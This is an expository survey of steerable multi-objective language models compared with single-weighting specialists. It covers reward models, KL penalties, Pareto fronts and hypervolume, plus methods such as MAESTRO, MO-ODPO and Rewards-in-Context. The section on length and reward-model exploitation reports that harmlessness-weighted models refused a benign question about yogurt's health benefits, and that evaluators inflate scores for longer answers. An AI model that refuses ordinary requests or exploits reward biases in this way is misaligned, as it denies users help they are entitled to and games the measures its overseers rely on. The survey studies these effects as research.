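# Performance and compute costs of steerable multi-objective models compared with models trained for one fixed weighting

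## Steerable models and models trained for one weighting

With a steerable multi-objective language model, a user or operator can change the balance between several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, after training. In the usual alternative, the developer fixes the balance before training, and anyone who wants a different one must train again or find another model. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training pipeline as a commitment to one average preference of the developer's choosing.

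People want different balances between objectives. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) gives two everyday examples: a longer answer can help more but is less concise, and a maximally cautious answer can be less useful. A model that accepts any balance would be convenient, but one set of parameters, or a blend of a few sets, has to replace a whole collection of models, each of which could have used all its capacity for a single balance. The steerable model may score worse than the model it replaces, and it has its own requirements for training compute, memory and serving. Most of the evidence on these drawbacks comes from models of up to 27 billion parameters, with two or three objectives, scored by other models rather than people.

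### Learning from preferences

Researchers call the language model being trained a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y.

A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y), which is higher for better responses. Labelers choose between two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust r until it predicts those choices well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the common assumption that labelers prefer y1 to y2 with probability σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

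Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the reward model. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process can drift into text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximize

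average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, normally the model that training started from. The constant β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty also preserves some variety in the responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same penalized objective without a separate reward model or generating responses during training. It expresses the reward through the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, which turns the loss for fitting a reward model into one for training the policy directly on the recorded comparisons.

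None of this settles which parameters change during training. Updating all of them produces a full new copy of the model for every run, and much of this literature trains adapters instead. The standard kind comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). Take a weight matrix W0 of the base model, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W0 as it is and learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. The adapted layer uses

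W = W0 + BA.

B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. If W0 is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. One base model can work with many adapters, either one at a time or added together, and several of the steerable designs depend on adding them together.

### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

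With M objectives there are M reward models, r1 to rM. A weighting w is a list of M non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the weighted reward is

r_w = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + … + wM rM.

A specialist for w is a model trained to maximize r_w under the same KL penalty as before. A model trained for a 50/50 weighting is a specialist, just like one trained for helpfulness alone. In theory, the best policy for each weighting is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_w(x, y)/β), which shifts the reference model's probabilities toward responses with a high weighted reward. Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, since that requires a sum over all possible responses, so training a specialist only approximates it.

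Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. If one reward model's scores range over twenty points and another's over two, the first dominates the sum at 50/50. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) address this by standardizing each objective's scores within a group of responses to the same prompt before applying the weights. They note that the resulting update need not maximize any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards. A weight of 0.5 therefore does not mean quite the same thing in every experiment.

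*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows how one steerable model's response changes with the weighting when a user asks which animals he or she can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals from deer and ducks to elk, moose and bear. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it lists game animals and adds advice to check local laws and obtain licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer. Suppose two reward models scored these three responses as follows (the scores are invented for illustration).

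| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | r_w, 0.8 on helpfulness | r_w, 0.5 on helpfulness | r_w, 0.2 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.76** | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| List with legal advice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.55 | **0.82** |

Each response scores highest at one of the three weightings. None is better than another on both objectives, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without a loss on another. A poorer list without legal advice, scoring 0.6 and 0.2, would lie off the front because the list with the advice scores higher on both objectives.

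For whole models, the outcomes are average scores over many prompts, and the front is a curve (a surface, with three objectives) along which a developer can trade one average against another. A perfect specialist lies on this front whenever all its weights are positive. Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantee is weaker at a weighting such as (1, 0), where harmlessness has zero weight and training can therefore miss improvements in it that would not lower the other score.

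Weighted sums can also miss some outcomes. In the example above, a response scoring 0.4 and 0.8 would be on the front, but no weighting would select it. Randomizing between responses makes this less of a problem. A policy that gave the list with legal advice half the time and refused the other half would average 0.40 and 0.85, which is better.

The true front for a language model is unknown. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) notes that better data, a better algorithm or a better starting model could push it outward, so it is defined only for a given training procedure. Researchers therefore compare the fronts that different methods reach, for instance by hypervolume, the area or volume of scores that a method's outcomes dominate.

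### The options compared

The direct approach, called MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback) in this literature, is to train one specialist per weighting by running ordinary reinforcement learning on r_w with w fixed. Serving N weightings takes N training runs and N stored models or adapters. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, replace the reinforcement learning with an extension of DPO called MODPO, which makes each run simpler but still produces one model per weighting. Tsoi and Dönmez call a set of MODPO models a steerable family because a user can choose among its members. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, say that MODPO is not steerable because a new weighting requires new training. This stricter usage is more useful for counting training runs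 and stored models, and it makes a MODPO family a set of specialists.

A preference-conditioned model takes the weighting as an input. Each training step draws a random weighting, gives it to the model, and scores the response with the corresponding r_w. Training usually aims to maximize the weighted reward averaged over all the weightings drawn. A model can do well on this average but poorly at one weighting, which is one way it can fall short of a specialist. The weighting can be stated in the prompt, as when Lee and colleagues prepend a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" to the user's question. It can also be applied to the parameters. Karouzos and Aletras keep one adapter per objective over an unchanged base model and add the adapters together in proportion to the weights.

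Merging puts off the whole matter of mixed weightings until training is over. In the basic recipe of Rame and colleagues, M experts start from the same model, and each trains on one objective. The merged model for a weighting w then has the parameters

θ(w) = w1 θ1 + w2 θ2 + … + wM θM,

where θ1 to θM are the parameters of the experts. A new weighting needs a new average and no further training. At (1, 0) the merged model simply is the first expert, which is also the specialist for that weighting, so there is no gap to close at the corners. In between, no training run has ever scored the blend, and whether it behaves like a model trained for that weighting is an empirical matter. The formula resembles the adapter sum of Karouzos and Aletras, but their adapters train together as blends, under many weightings, while the experts of Rame and colleagues train apart.

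### Counting the specialists

If an operator offers weights in steps of 0.1, the precision to which Gupta and colleagues round, each weighting divides ten tenths among M objectives. The number of possible weightings is therefore the binomial coefficient C(10 + M − 1, M − 1).

| Objectives (M) | Specialists on the full grid | Experts to merge | Preference-conditioned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
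| 3 | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 286 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 5 | 1 |

Halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number of specialists, each of which needs its own training run, from 11 to 21 for two objectives and from 1,001 to 10,626 for five. Gupta and colleagues write that this number grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but for a fixed step of 0.1 it grows as a polynomial of degree ten.

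Rame and colleagues argue for a fine grid of weightings because a small change in preferences can change the best solution a great deal. The hunting example partly supports this. The winning response switches from the refusal to the list with legal advice when the weight on helpfulness passes one third, and from that list to the bare one at about 0.71. Other changes of weight don't alter the winner, so most points on a fine grid would be wasted, but a developer cannot know in advance which ones. The KL penalty makes the best policy shift gradually with the weighting instead of jumping, and the shift is more gradual when β is larger. An operator offering three settings on two objectives needs three specialists and may have little use for a steerable model. The case for steering is strongest when there are many weightings, or when nobody knows them before training, as when they differ from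 user to user and change over time.

To save compute, the experiments cover only some of the possible weightings. Karouzos and Aletras train specialists at five weightings for two objectives, and Lee and colleagues test their three-objective models at 13 weightings rather than 66. Comparisons with specialists therefore cover only a few points along the front, and often no specialist exists for the weightings in between.

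The table also shows only the number of models, so the ratio of 66 to 1 doesn't measure the difference in compute or storage. A conditioned model may take longer to train than a specialist, and an adapter needs far less storage than a full model.

The objectives can also represent groups of people instead of qualities of an answer. If a separate reward model is fitted to each group's judgments, w sets each group's share of influence over the model's behavior. Ten groups then mean ten objectives, and the grid in steps of 0.1 has 92,378 points. Rame and colleagues motivate their work with human disagreement over aesthetics, politics and fairness, and Zhou and colleagues with the idea of different models for groups with different values. But nearly all the measurements concern qualities. In Rame and colleagues' news summarization experiment, for example, one reward model focuses on completeness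 and another evaluates factuality. The judgments of two groups may conflict on different answers than the scores of these reward models do, and more or less often, so the gap measured for helpfulness and harmlessness may differ from the gap for two groups of people.

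## What it means to match a specialist

A steerable model can do better than a set of specialists on one common measure and worse on another, even when both measures are calculated from the same test scores. The most direct way to measure the performance lost to steerability is to compare the steerable model with the specialist at the same weighting.

### The gap at one weighting

Let J_spec(w) be the list of average scores, one per objective, of the specialist trained for w. Let J_steer(w) be the steerable model's averages when a user sets it to w. The gap is the difference between the two weighted scores,

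gap(w) = w · J_spec(w) − w · J_steer(w),

where the dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. A positive gap means that the steerable model falls short. Both lists have to come from the same test prompts and the same evaluators.

The gap in weighted score between a steerable model and a specialist is in the reward models' units, so its size means little on its own. A gap of 0.15 is large if training raised the specialist's weighted score by 0.3, and small if the increase was 3. The gap also doesn't show how the models score on each objective. At equal weights, models that score (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.5) on two objectives have the same weighted score, but an operator who needs at least 0.6 on the second objective can use only the first model.

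The sign of the difference between two models' scores also matters. Tsoi and Dönmez compare merged models with directly trained ones by the absolute difference on each objective, so a merged model that outscored the trained one would look as distant as one that fell short by the same amount. This measures resemblance, which is useful to an operator who wants predictable behavior, but it does not measure lost performance.

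### One set of scores, several verdicts

Suppose a developer trains specialists at three weightings of two objectives and tests a steerable model at the same three (the scores are invented).

| Weighting | Specialist's scores | Steerable model's scores | Specialist, weighted | Steerable, weighted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (0.85, 0.4) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.7) | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
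| (0, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (0.4, 0.85) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Hypervolume is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from the reference point to each outcome, with overlaps counted once. With the reference point at (0, 0), the specialists cover 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.61, and the steerable model covers 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.6425. The steerable model scores higher on hypervolume and at equal weights, but it scores 0.15 lower than the specialist for a user who cares about only one objective. Hypervolume favors a strong compromise here because the outcome (0.75, 0.75) alone covers 0.5625, while the specialist's (1, 0.2) covers only 0.2.

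Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) reverses the ranking, with the specialists at 3.61 and the steerable model at 3.34. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this sensitivity. Lee and colleagues set the point on each objective a tenth of the range below the lowest score of any compared method. Under that rule, the point in the example is (0.12, 0.12), and the steerable model leads by 0.45 to 0.38. Adding a poor third method that scores (−1, −1) moves the point to (−1.2, −1.2), and the specialists then lead by 4.45 to 4.12, even though neither model has changed.

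Hypervolume also depends on how many outcomes each method contributes. Without the middle specialist, the specialists' area would drop from 0.61 to 0.36, even though the other two would be unchanged. Karouzos and Aletras evaluate their steerable model at eleven weightings but have specialists at only five, so their hypervolume comparison somewhat favors the steerable model.

Span, the difference between a model's highest and lowest score on an objective, is 0.8 for the specialists and 0.45 for the steerable model. A wide span is useful only if the outcomes along it are good. In Karouzos and Aletras's math task, a method that routes between separately trained experts had an accuracy span of 0.767 on the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.483 for their own method. The routing method still had the lower hypervolume because its extra range was at low accuracy.

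A reversal occurs when an objective's weight rises from one weighting to the next but its score falls. Karouzos and Aletras count any fall larger than one millionth, so a trivial fall counts as much as a serious one. Eleven weightings give ten steps, and the score of a model that ignored the weighting and varied at random would fall on about five of them. Counting reversals can reveal a fault that hypervolume doesn't show. If the steerable model in the example swapped its two extreme outcomes, its hypervolume and spans would stay the same, but it would have four reversals and a gap of 0.60 at each extreme.

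The score of the worst-served weighting is the lowest weighted score a model gets anywhere on the grid. In the example, this is 0.70 for the specialists and 0.75 for the steerable model, both at equal weights, the only weighting where the steerable model scores higher. A low score can simply mean that the compromise is hard for any model. Lee and colleagues also report a "preference gap", the difference between a model's scores on its best-served and worst-served weightings. Despite its name, this gap does not compare the model with a specialist, and they caution that a model can have a small gap by ignoring the weighting.

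Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning outside language models offers measures closer to what a user gets. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) remarks that measures of front quality "give little information to the end user" and turns to expected utility, the average weighted score over many weightings. *On Preference Coverage Collapse* calculates this from the outcome that the model returns for each requested weighting, while *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the best outcome in the whole set, whichever weighting produced it. The second version assumes that the user tries every setting and keeps the best, so it would miss the swapped extremes.

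| Measure in the example | Specialists | Steerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 3.61 | 3.34 |
| Span on each objective | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Reversals | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the worst-served weighting | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average score at the three requested weightings | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Average over all weightings, best outcome in the set | 0.81 | 0.77 |

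Maximal utility loss is a stricter measure than these averages. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes it as the most that any user loses by choosing from a given set of policies instead of from all the possibly optimal ones. The optimal policies are unknown, but if trained specialists stand in for them, the measure becomes the largest gap over the tested weightings, which is 0.15 in the example. Lee and colleagues note that one could measure this gap for their model, but their tables of front quality leave out the specialists, so readers have to judge the match from plots.

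### Can a steerable model beat a specialist?

There is a simple argument that it cannot.

1. The specialist for w has the highest weighted score at w of all the policies in its class, meaning all those that its architecture can express.
2. A steerable model fixed at w is an ordinary policy, and it belongs to that class.
3. Therefore the specialist scores at least as high at w, and the gap is at least zero.

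Lee and colleagues give a version of this in their theoretical appendix. They define V*(w) as the highest weighted score their conditioned network could reach at w with any setting of its parameters, so no trained version can exceed it. Because this maximum is taken over the steerable model's own network, the class membership in step 2 holds by definition. They split the possible shortfall from V* into a part due to the KL penalty and a part that includes the performance lost by sharing one model among all weightings.

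The argument is valid, but V*(w) is an ideal that the trained specialists used in experiments may not reach. Karouzos and Aletras report a steerable model that, at equal weights, outscores all ten of its specialists on both objectives, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false in that experiment.

A specialist may not have the highest weighted score, because its training also counts the KL penalty, while the evaluation usually counts only the reward. For example, if the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, a specialist that scores 0.70 at a KL distance of 0.5 has a penalized score of 0.65, while a steerable model that scores 0.75 at a distance of 1.2 has a penalized score of 0.63. The published comparison would then rank the steerable model higher, even though the specialist does better on the objective it was trained for. Standardizing rewards within groups of responses, as Karouzos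 and Aletras do, makes the training objective differ further from the evaluation score. Even a specialist that was perfect on its training prompts could lose on the test prompts.

Specialists may also be under-trained. Karouzos and Aletras stop every run after 500 updates, when the specialists may still be improving. Training on other weightings may help a steerable model improve more in the same number of updates. A specialist for equal weights learns only from its own responses and may seldom produce a careful refusal or a very detailed answer. A steerable model produces plenty of both at its extreme settings and can apply what it learns there to equal weights. This cannot raise the ceiling in the argument, but it can bring a model closer to it. However, the steerable model must also divide its updates among all weightings, which gives an advantage to the specialist because it trains on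 only one.

The claim that the steerable model at a given weighting belongs to the specialist's model class can also fail. Karouzos and Aletras give each specialist one adapter of rank 8, but the sum of two such adapters in their steerable model can have rank 16, which no specialist can reach. This problem disappears at the extremes, such as (1, 0), where only one adapter counts. A prompt-conditioned model has a different advantage, because its prompt states the weighting and, in Lee and colleagues' setup, describes each objective. The KL penalty then measures its distance from a base model that is given the same instructions and may already favor the desired behavior. Giving the specialist the same text would remove this difference. The claim is safer for merged models. An average of fully fine-tuned models is another setting of the same parameters, and Tsoi and Dönmez average the two matrices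 of their adapters separately, which keeps the rank unchanged.

A negative gap, where the steerable model outscores the specialist at weighting w, mostly shows that a better specialist was available, because the developer could fix the steerable model at w and use that as the specialist. Karouzos and Aletras point out that, for a fixed weighting, their mixed adapters can be merged into the base weights, which leaves a single ordinary model. The developer could also keep training this model at w alone. Any rise in its score would be a lower bound on how far the steerable model had been from the best policy in its class.

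### Conditions of a fair comparison

A developer can give each model the same compute, or give the steerable model the same compute as all the specialists combined. Karouzos and Aletras generate 32,000 training responses for the steerable model and the same number for each of the five specialists. Equal compute per model is the right choice for measuring how much performance is lost by using one model for all the weightings, provided the developer separately reports the difference in total compute. If the five specialists split 32,000 responses, each would get only 6,400, and the steerable model might do better only because the specialists were trained so briefly.

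The number of trainable parameters is harder to match. On the 9-billion-parameter model, Karouzos and Aletras's two adapters together have 13.2 million parameters, twice the 6.6 million in a specialist. Using specialists of rank 16 would remove this advantage.

A steerable model and a specialist trained with the same KL coefficient end up at different KL distances from the reference policy. Lee and colleagues show why with the limiting case of a shared policy that ignores the weighting. Let β be the KL coefficient and μ_m the average weight on objective m during training. The best such policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(μ · r/β), so objective m acts on it with strength μ_m/β, compared with 1/β in an expert trained on objective m alone. With M objectives sampled symmetrically, μ_m is 1/M, and the shared policy needs a coefficient of β/M to match the expert's strength. A model that does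 respond to the weighting needs a smaller correction, but nobody can compute its size in advance. Lee and colleagues saw gains when they scaled the coefficient down, but those runs also had a higher target for the KL distance, which may account for part of the gain. It is safer to measure each model's KL distance and compare scores where the distances are equal.

Random variation between training runs can be as large as the gaps between steerable models and specialists. Lee and colleagues tested methods on two pairs of objectives, and the standard deviations of the methods' worst-served scores over five seeds ranged from 0.018 to 0.125. Tsoi and Dönmez train each model once and compute confidence intervals by resampling the test prompts, so their intervals reflect variation from the choice of prompts but not from training. Karouzos and Aletras report no repeated runs, and some of their test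 sets are small. In one comparison on 111 rewritten comments, the steerable model protects personal attributes in 45.95% of the comments and the specialist in 45.05%, a difference of one comment.

Small samples also make it easy to mistake inconclusive results for a match. In five of Tsoi and Dönmez's ten comparisons between merged and directly trained models, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. They rightly report that they detected no difference, rather than that the models are equivalent. To claim a match, a developer would need to set the largest tolerable gap beforehand and then show that the whole interval lies below it.

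Comparisons with specialists can easily overlook tuning effort. Lee and colleagues try several learning rates for two competing methods that they had to reimplement. They also retrain their own model and its strongest merged competitor at three learning rates, and their model stays ahead at all three. They do not retrain the specialists this way. A company that needed only one weighting would tune its model for that weighting, so a specialist trained with shared default settings probably understates what the company could achieve.

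### Length and reward-model exploitation

All of this assumes that the scores measure quality. If a reward model was trained on comparisons that the longer response usually won, it may score longer responses higher regardless of quality. Suppose a specialist's true advantage is 0.05, its answers run 200 words longer than the steerable model's, and the evaluator adds 0.05 for every 100 words. The measured gap is then 0.15, two thirds of which is due to length. As Tsoi and Dönmez argue, a constant bias in the evaluator cancels out of a comparison. A bias toward length cancels only if both models write equally long answers. Repetition can lower scores, and Tsoi and Dönmez found on one dataset that suppressing it at generation time raised the scores without any change to the models. Evaluations should therefore report length and repetition alongside the scores, measured under the same decoding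 settings.

Reward-model exploitation is the broader problem, in which training finds responses that the reward model overrates. At weightings that favored harmlessness, Lee and colleagues' models refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training rewarded the refusal, but a separate reward model penalized it. All the methods they compared had this problem, but it need not affect every method equally. Needless refusals raise the training reward most for a harmlessness specialist. A steerable model that made fewer of them would show a positive gap on the training reward even though its answers were better.

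For this reason, a comparison needs evaluators that played no part in training, and Lee and colleagues rescored their models' responses with such evaluators. A gap on the training reward shows how much less the steerable model was optimized for that reward, while a gap on the other evaluators shows whether its responses are also worse by measures not used in training. The argument that a steerable model cannot beat a specialist applies only to the training reward, since the specialist was never trained to maximize the other scores.

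Some test scorers are more independent of the training reward than others. Karouzos and Aletras train and test their rewriting models with the same two scorers. Tsoi and Dönmez score many of their responses with ArmoRM, a reward model they did not train against, but ArmoRM's own training data included both of the datasets they used it on. Two reward models fitted to similar comparisons can both give higher scores to long answers or to refusals, and agreement between them would not reveal this shared bias. Human ratings of the same responses would be a stronger check, but most of the published gaps come from reward models alone.

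## Models told the weighting in the prompt

The simplest way to serve every weighting with one model is to state the weighting in the prompt. This needs no extra parameters, and a user can change the weighting by editing a few words. The drawback is that nothing else steers the model toward the right behavior.

### From a weighting to an update

One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a weighting at random, for example 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness.
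2. Write it in front of the user's question.
3. Let the model generate a response.
4. Score the response on every objective.
5. Combine the scores into one weighted score.
6. Update the model so that responses with a high weighted score become more probable when this weighting precedes the question.

In step 4, the reward models receive the original question without the weighting, as Gupta and colleagues specify. Mentioning the weights therefore doesn't earn a response a higher reward.

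The wording of the prefix varies. MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO; Gupta and colleagues) gives the name of each objective followed by its weight. MOC (multi-objective control; He and colleagues) uses numbered tags, so the model has to learn during training what each tag stands for. MAESTRO (Lee and colleagues) states percentages in ordinary English and adds a short description of each objective. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions, the model reached less far toward the extremes, so part of the steering relies on the starting model's existing ability to follow instructions.

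The update in step 6 also varies. MOC and MAESTRO use PPO. MO-ODPO generates two responses to the same prompt and uses the one with the higher weighted score as the preferred response in DPO. If one response scores 0.2 higher on helpfulness and 0.1 lower on harmlessness, it is preferred whenever the weight on helpfulness is above one third. If it scored higher on both, it would be preferred at every weighting, and the pair would not teach the model to adjust to the weighting. Lee and colleagues point out that the method therefore needs a starting model whose responses already differ along both objectives.

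Nothing in this loop forces a model to use the weighting. In the hunting example, a model that always gave the list with legal advice would score 0.70 at every weighting. A model that always picked the best of the three responses would average about 0.78 over evenly spread weightings, only 0.08 more. Training can therefore easily produce a model that ignores the weighting and gives everybody the same decent compromise.

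### Target scores instead of weights

Rewards-in-Context, which Yang, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, puts scores rather than weights in the prompt. The developer scores a collection of responses, writes each response's scores in front of its question, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response. In later rounds, the developer generates new responses, keeps the high-scoring ones and fine-tunes the model again. An operator then writes the scores they want in the prompt.

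Users have weightings in mind, though, so the method needs a rule that turns a weighting into target scores, which depends on the lowest and highest values of each reward. The model has seen no examples of targets that are too high, and targets that are too low make its responses worse than they could be. He and colleagues also object that the method learns by imitation, with no step that directly increases the reward. In Gupta and colleagues' summarization experiment, Rewards-in-Context produced a wide spread of outcomes early in training but then stopped improving, while MO-ODPO started with a narrow spread that widened with further training.

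Rewards-in-Context showed a more serious weakness when Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. Although it had done well on the original reward models, its front now fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning, on both datasets. MAESTRO still had the outermost front. Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of Rewards-in-Context to its training, in which a model learns the biases of the particular reward models whose scores it is trained to hit. One of the datasets is a poor test because its original harmlessness model rewards needless refusals. The result on the other, BeaverTails, is stronger evidence because its questions really are harmful.

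MOC states weights in the prompt but also uses them as targets. Besides the weighted reward, its training includes a penalty,

max(0, MSE(average normalized scores, w) − 0.1),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the scores and the weights. At each step the method chooses how much the reward and the penalty count, using an approximation that keeps the work close to that of an ordinary PPO run. The normalization gives an average response a score of 1 on each objective, while the targets at 50/50 are 0.5. Taken literally, the penalty pushes the scores of an average response down.

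MOC therefore does not simply maximize the weighted score, as a toy task from He and colleagues shows. A fisherman has 200 steps, and on each he either fishes or gathers wood, succeeding half the time. Wood and fish add up to 100 in every outcome on the front. With a weight of 0.6 on wood, the highest weighted score is 60, which he gets by gathering only wood. MOC's target is amounts in proportion to the weights, or 60 wood and 40 fish, which scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52. He and colleagues count this proportional outcome as successful control and the all-wood specialist as a failure to follow the preference, although MOC's weighted score is 8 points lower. A user who says "60% wood" may well want the mixture, but in that case the weighted sum is the wrong objective for both MOC and the specialist.

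### Which weightings to train on

A prompt-conditioned model is sensitive to the weightings used in training. He et al. trained on a fixed list of eleven weightings, and the model still put its outcomes in the right order on four random sets of weightings outside that list. Most other methods draw weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α per objective. With two objectives, α = (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) concentrates them near 50/50, and (0.5, 0.5) makes the extremes more likely.

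Gupta and colleagues varied α on two datasets. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of assistant responses, low values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On TL;DR, where the model summarizes Reddit posts, high values made it write nearly the same kind of summary at every weighting. After trying five values, they found that 1.0 worked best on HH-RLHF and 0.7 on TL;DR.

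Lee and colleagues found a similar conflict within a single dataset. They trained on HH-RLHF with three fixed distributions, setting both parameters to 0.5, 1 or 5. The (5, 5) distribution was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Using (0.5, 0.5) recovered it. The two studies used different base models and training algorithms, so the sensitivity is unlikely to be specific to one setup.

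The usual training objective makes this problem worse, because a weighting that rarely comes up hardly affects the average. Suppose 10% of the sampled weightings are hard. A change that gains 0.1 on the other 90% and loses 0.1 on the hard ones raises the average by 0.08, so training will accept it. MAESTRO instead changes the distribution as training goes on, moving it toward the weightings where the model currently scores lowest. Each iteration begins by drawing eight weightings and generating a response for each. For every objective, the method compares each response with the other seven, which stops an objective with a large numerical range from dominating. It then updates each parameter of the distribution by

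α_i ← α_i · exp(−η g_i),

where g_i estimates how much the average weighted result would rise if α_i rose, and η is 0.1 for two objectives. If raising α_i would lead to weightings that the model already serves well, α_i shrinks. The model then trains on 64 responses with weightings from the updated distribution.

Lee and colleagues use a distribution over weightings instead of the single worst weighting because the worst one can change abruptly between steps. In their ablation on HH-RLHF, the adaptive distribution matched or beat all three fixed ones on both pairs of objectives. The improvement was modest for harmlessness and helpfulness and much larger for humor and helpfulness. With the adaptive distribution, the developer also doesn't have to search for a good α for every new pair.

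However, the method targets weightings where the model scores low, and a low score does not necessarily mean a large gap to the specialist. Lee and colleagues report that their distribution concentrates on compromises in the middle, where any model tends to score lower. Some of the training may therefore go to weightings where little improvement is possible, at the expense of the extremes.

### Comparisons with specialists

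Lee and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and TL;DR. On the first two datasets, they paired helpfulness with harmlessness or with humor. The helpfulness model rewards detail, while the "humor" classifier mostly rewards brief, casual replies. On TL;DR, they paired a summary's quality with its faithfulness to the post. They evaluated each pair at eleven weightings and trained a specialist model for each one. A MAESTRO run took about as much computing time as training one specialist. Lee and colleagues conclude from their plots that MAESTRO matches or exceeds the specialists on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

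The hypervolumes are averages over five training runs and are reported for the other steerable methods. Bone Soups merges expert models, each trained on a mixed weighting, and Panacea puts the weighting into an adapter's parameters.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Humor and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Summary quality and faithfulness (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
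| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

MAESTRO's lead on BeaverTails is several times larger than the variation between runs. On TL;DR, it leads Bone Soups by only 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the two are level. MAESTRO also has the highest average weighted score at the requested weightings on BeaverTails (1.32 against 1.12 for Bone Soups on harmlessness and helpfulness), but only the third highest on TL;DR.

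These five-run results also include some specialists, because a rewarded soup at (1, 0) or (0, 1) is just one of its experts. Lee and colleagues report each method's lowest weighted score and its preference gap, which add up to its highest weighted score. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, the highest score is 0.29 + 2.03 = 2.32 for the rewarded soup and 0.76 + 1.16 = 1.92 for MAESTRO. The soup almost certainly gets its highest score at one of the extremes, where it doesn't have to compromise between objectives. If so, a specialist beats MAESTRO there by at least 0.40, far more than the variation between runs. For humor and helpfulness, the soup's highest score is 2.35 and MAESTRO's is 2.19. On TL;DR, MAESTRO's is higher, at 1.87 to the soup's 1.68.

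So "matches or exceeds" may not hold for every weighting. MAESTRO's advantage on BeaverTails comes from compromises between the objectives, which count heavily in hypervolume, and an operator who cared about only one objective could still do better with a specialist. This fits the way MAESTRO chooses its training weightings. The KL penalty may also contribute, since a shared model tends to move less far from its starting point than an expert trained with the same coefficient.

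Gupta and colleagues compare MO-ODPO mainly with other steerable methods, using two small versions of Google's PaLM 2. MO-ODPO beat all of them except a soup of experts that were also trained with online DPO. That soup scored highest on each separate objective but offered worse trade-offs between them, much like the soups in Lee and colleagues' results. An automated judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also preferred MO-ODPO's responses to those of the other steerable methods, by 3 to 15 percentage points. MO-ODPO's lead in reward came partly from longer responses. With a penalty of 0.002 per token, on rewards that run roughly from 0 to 1, it stayed ahead but by much less.

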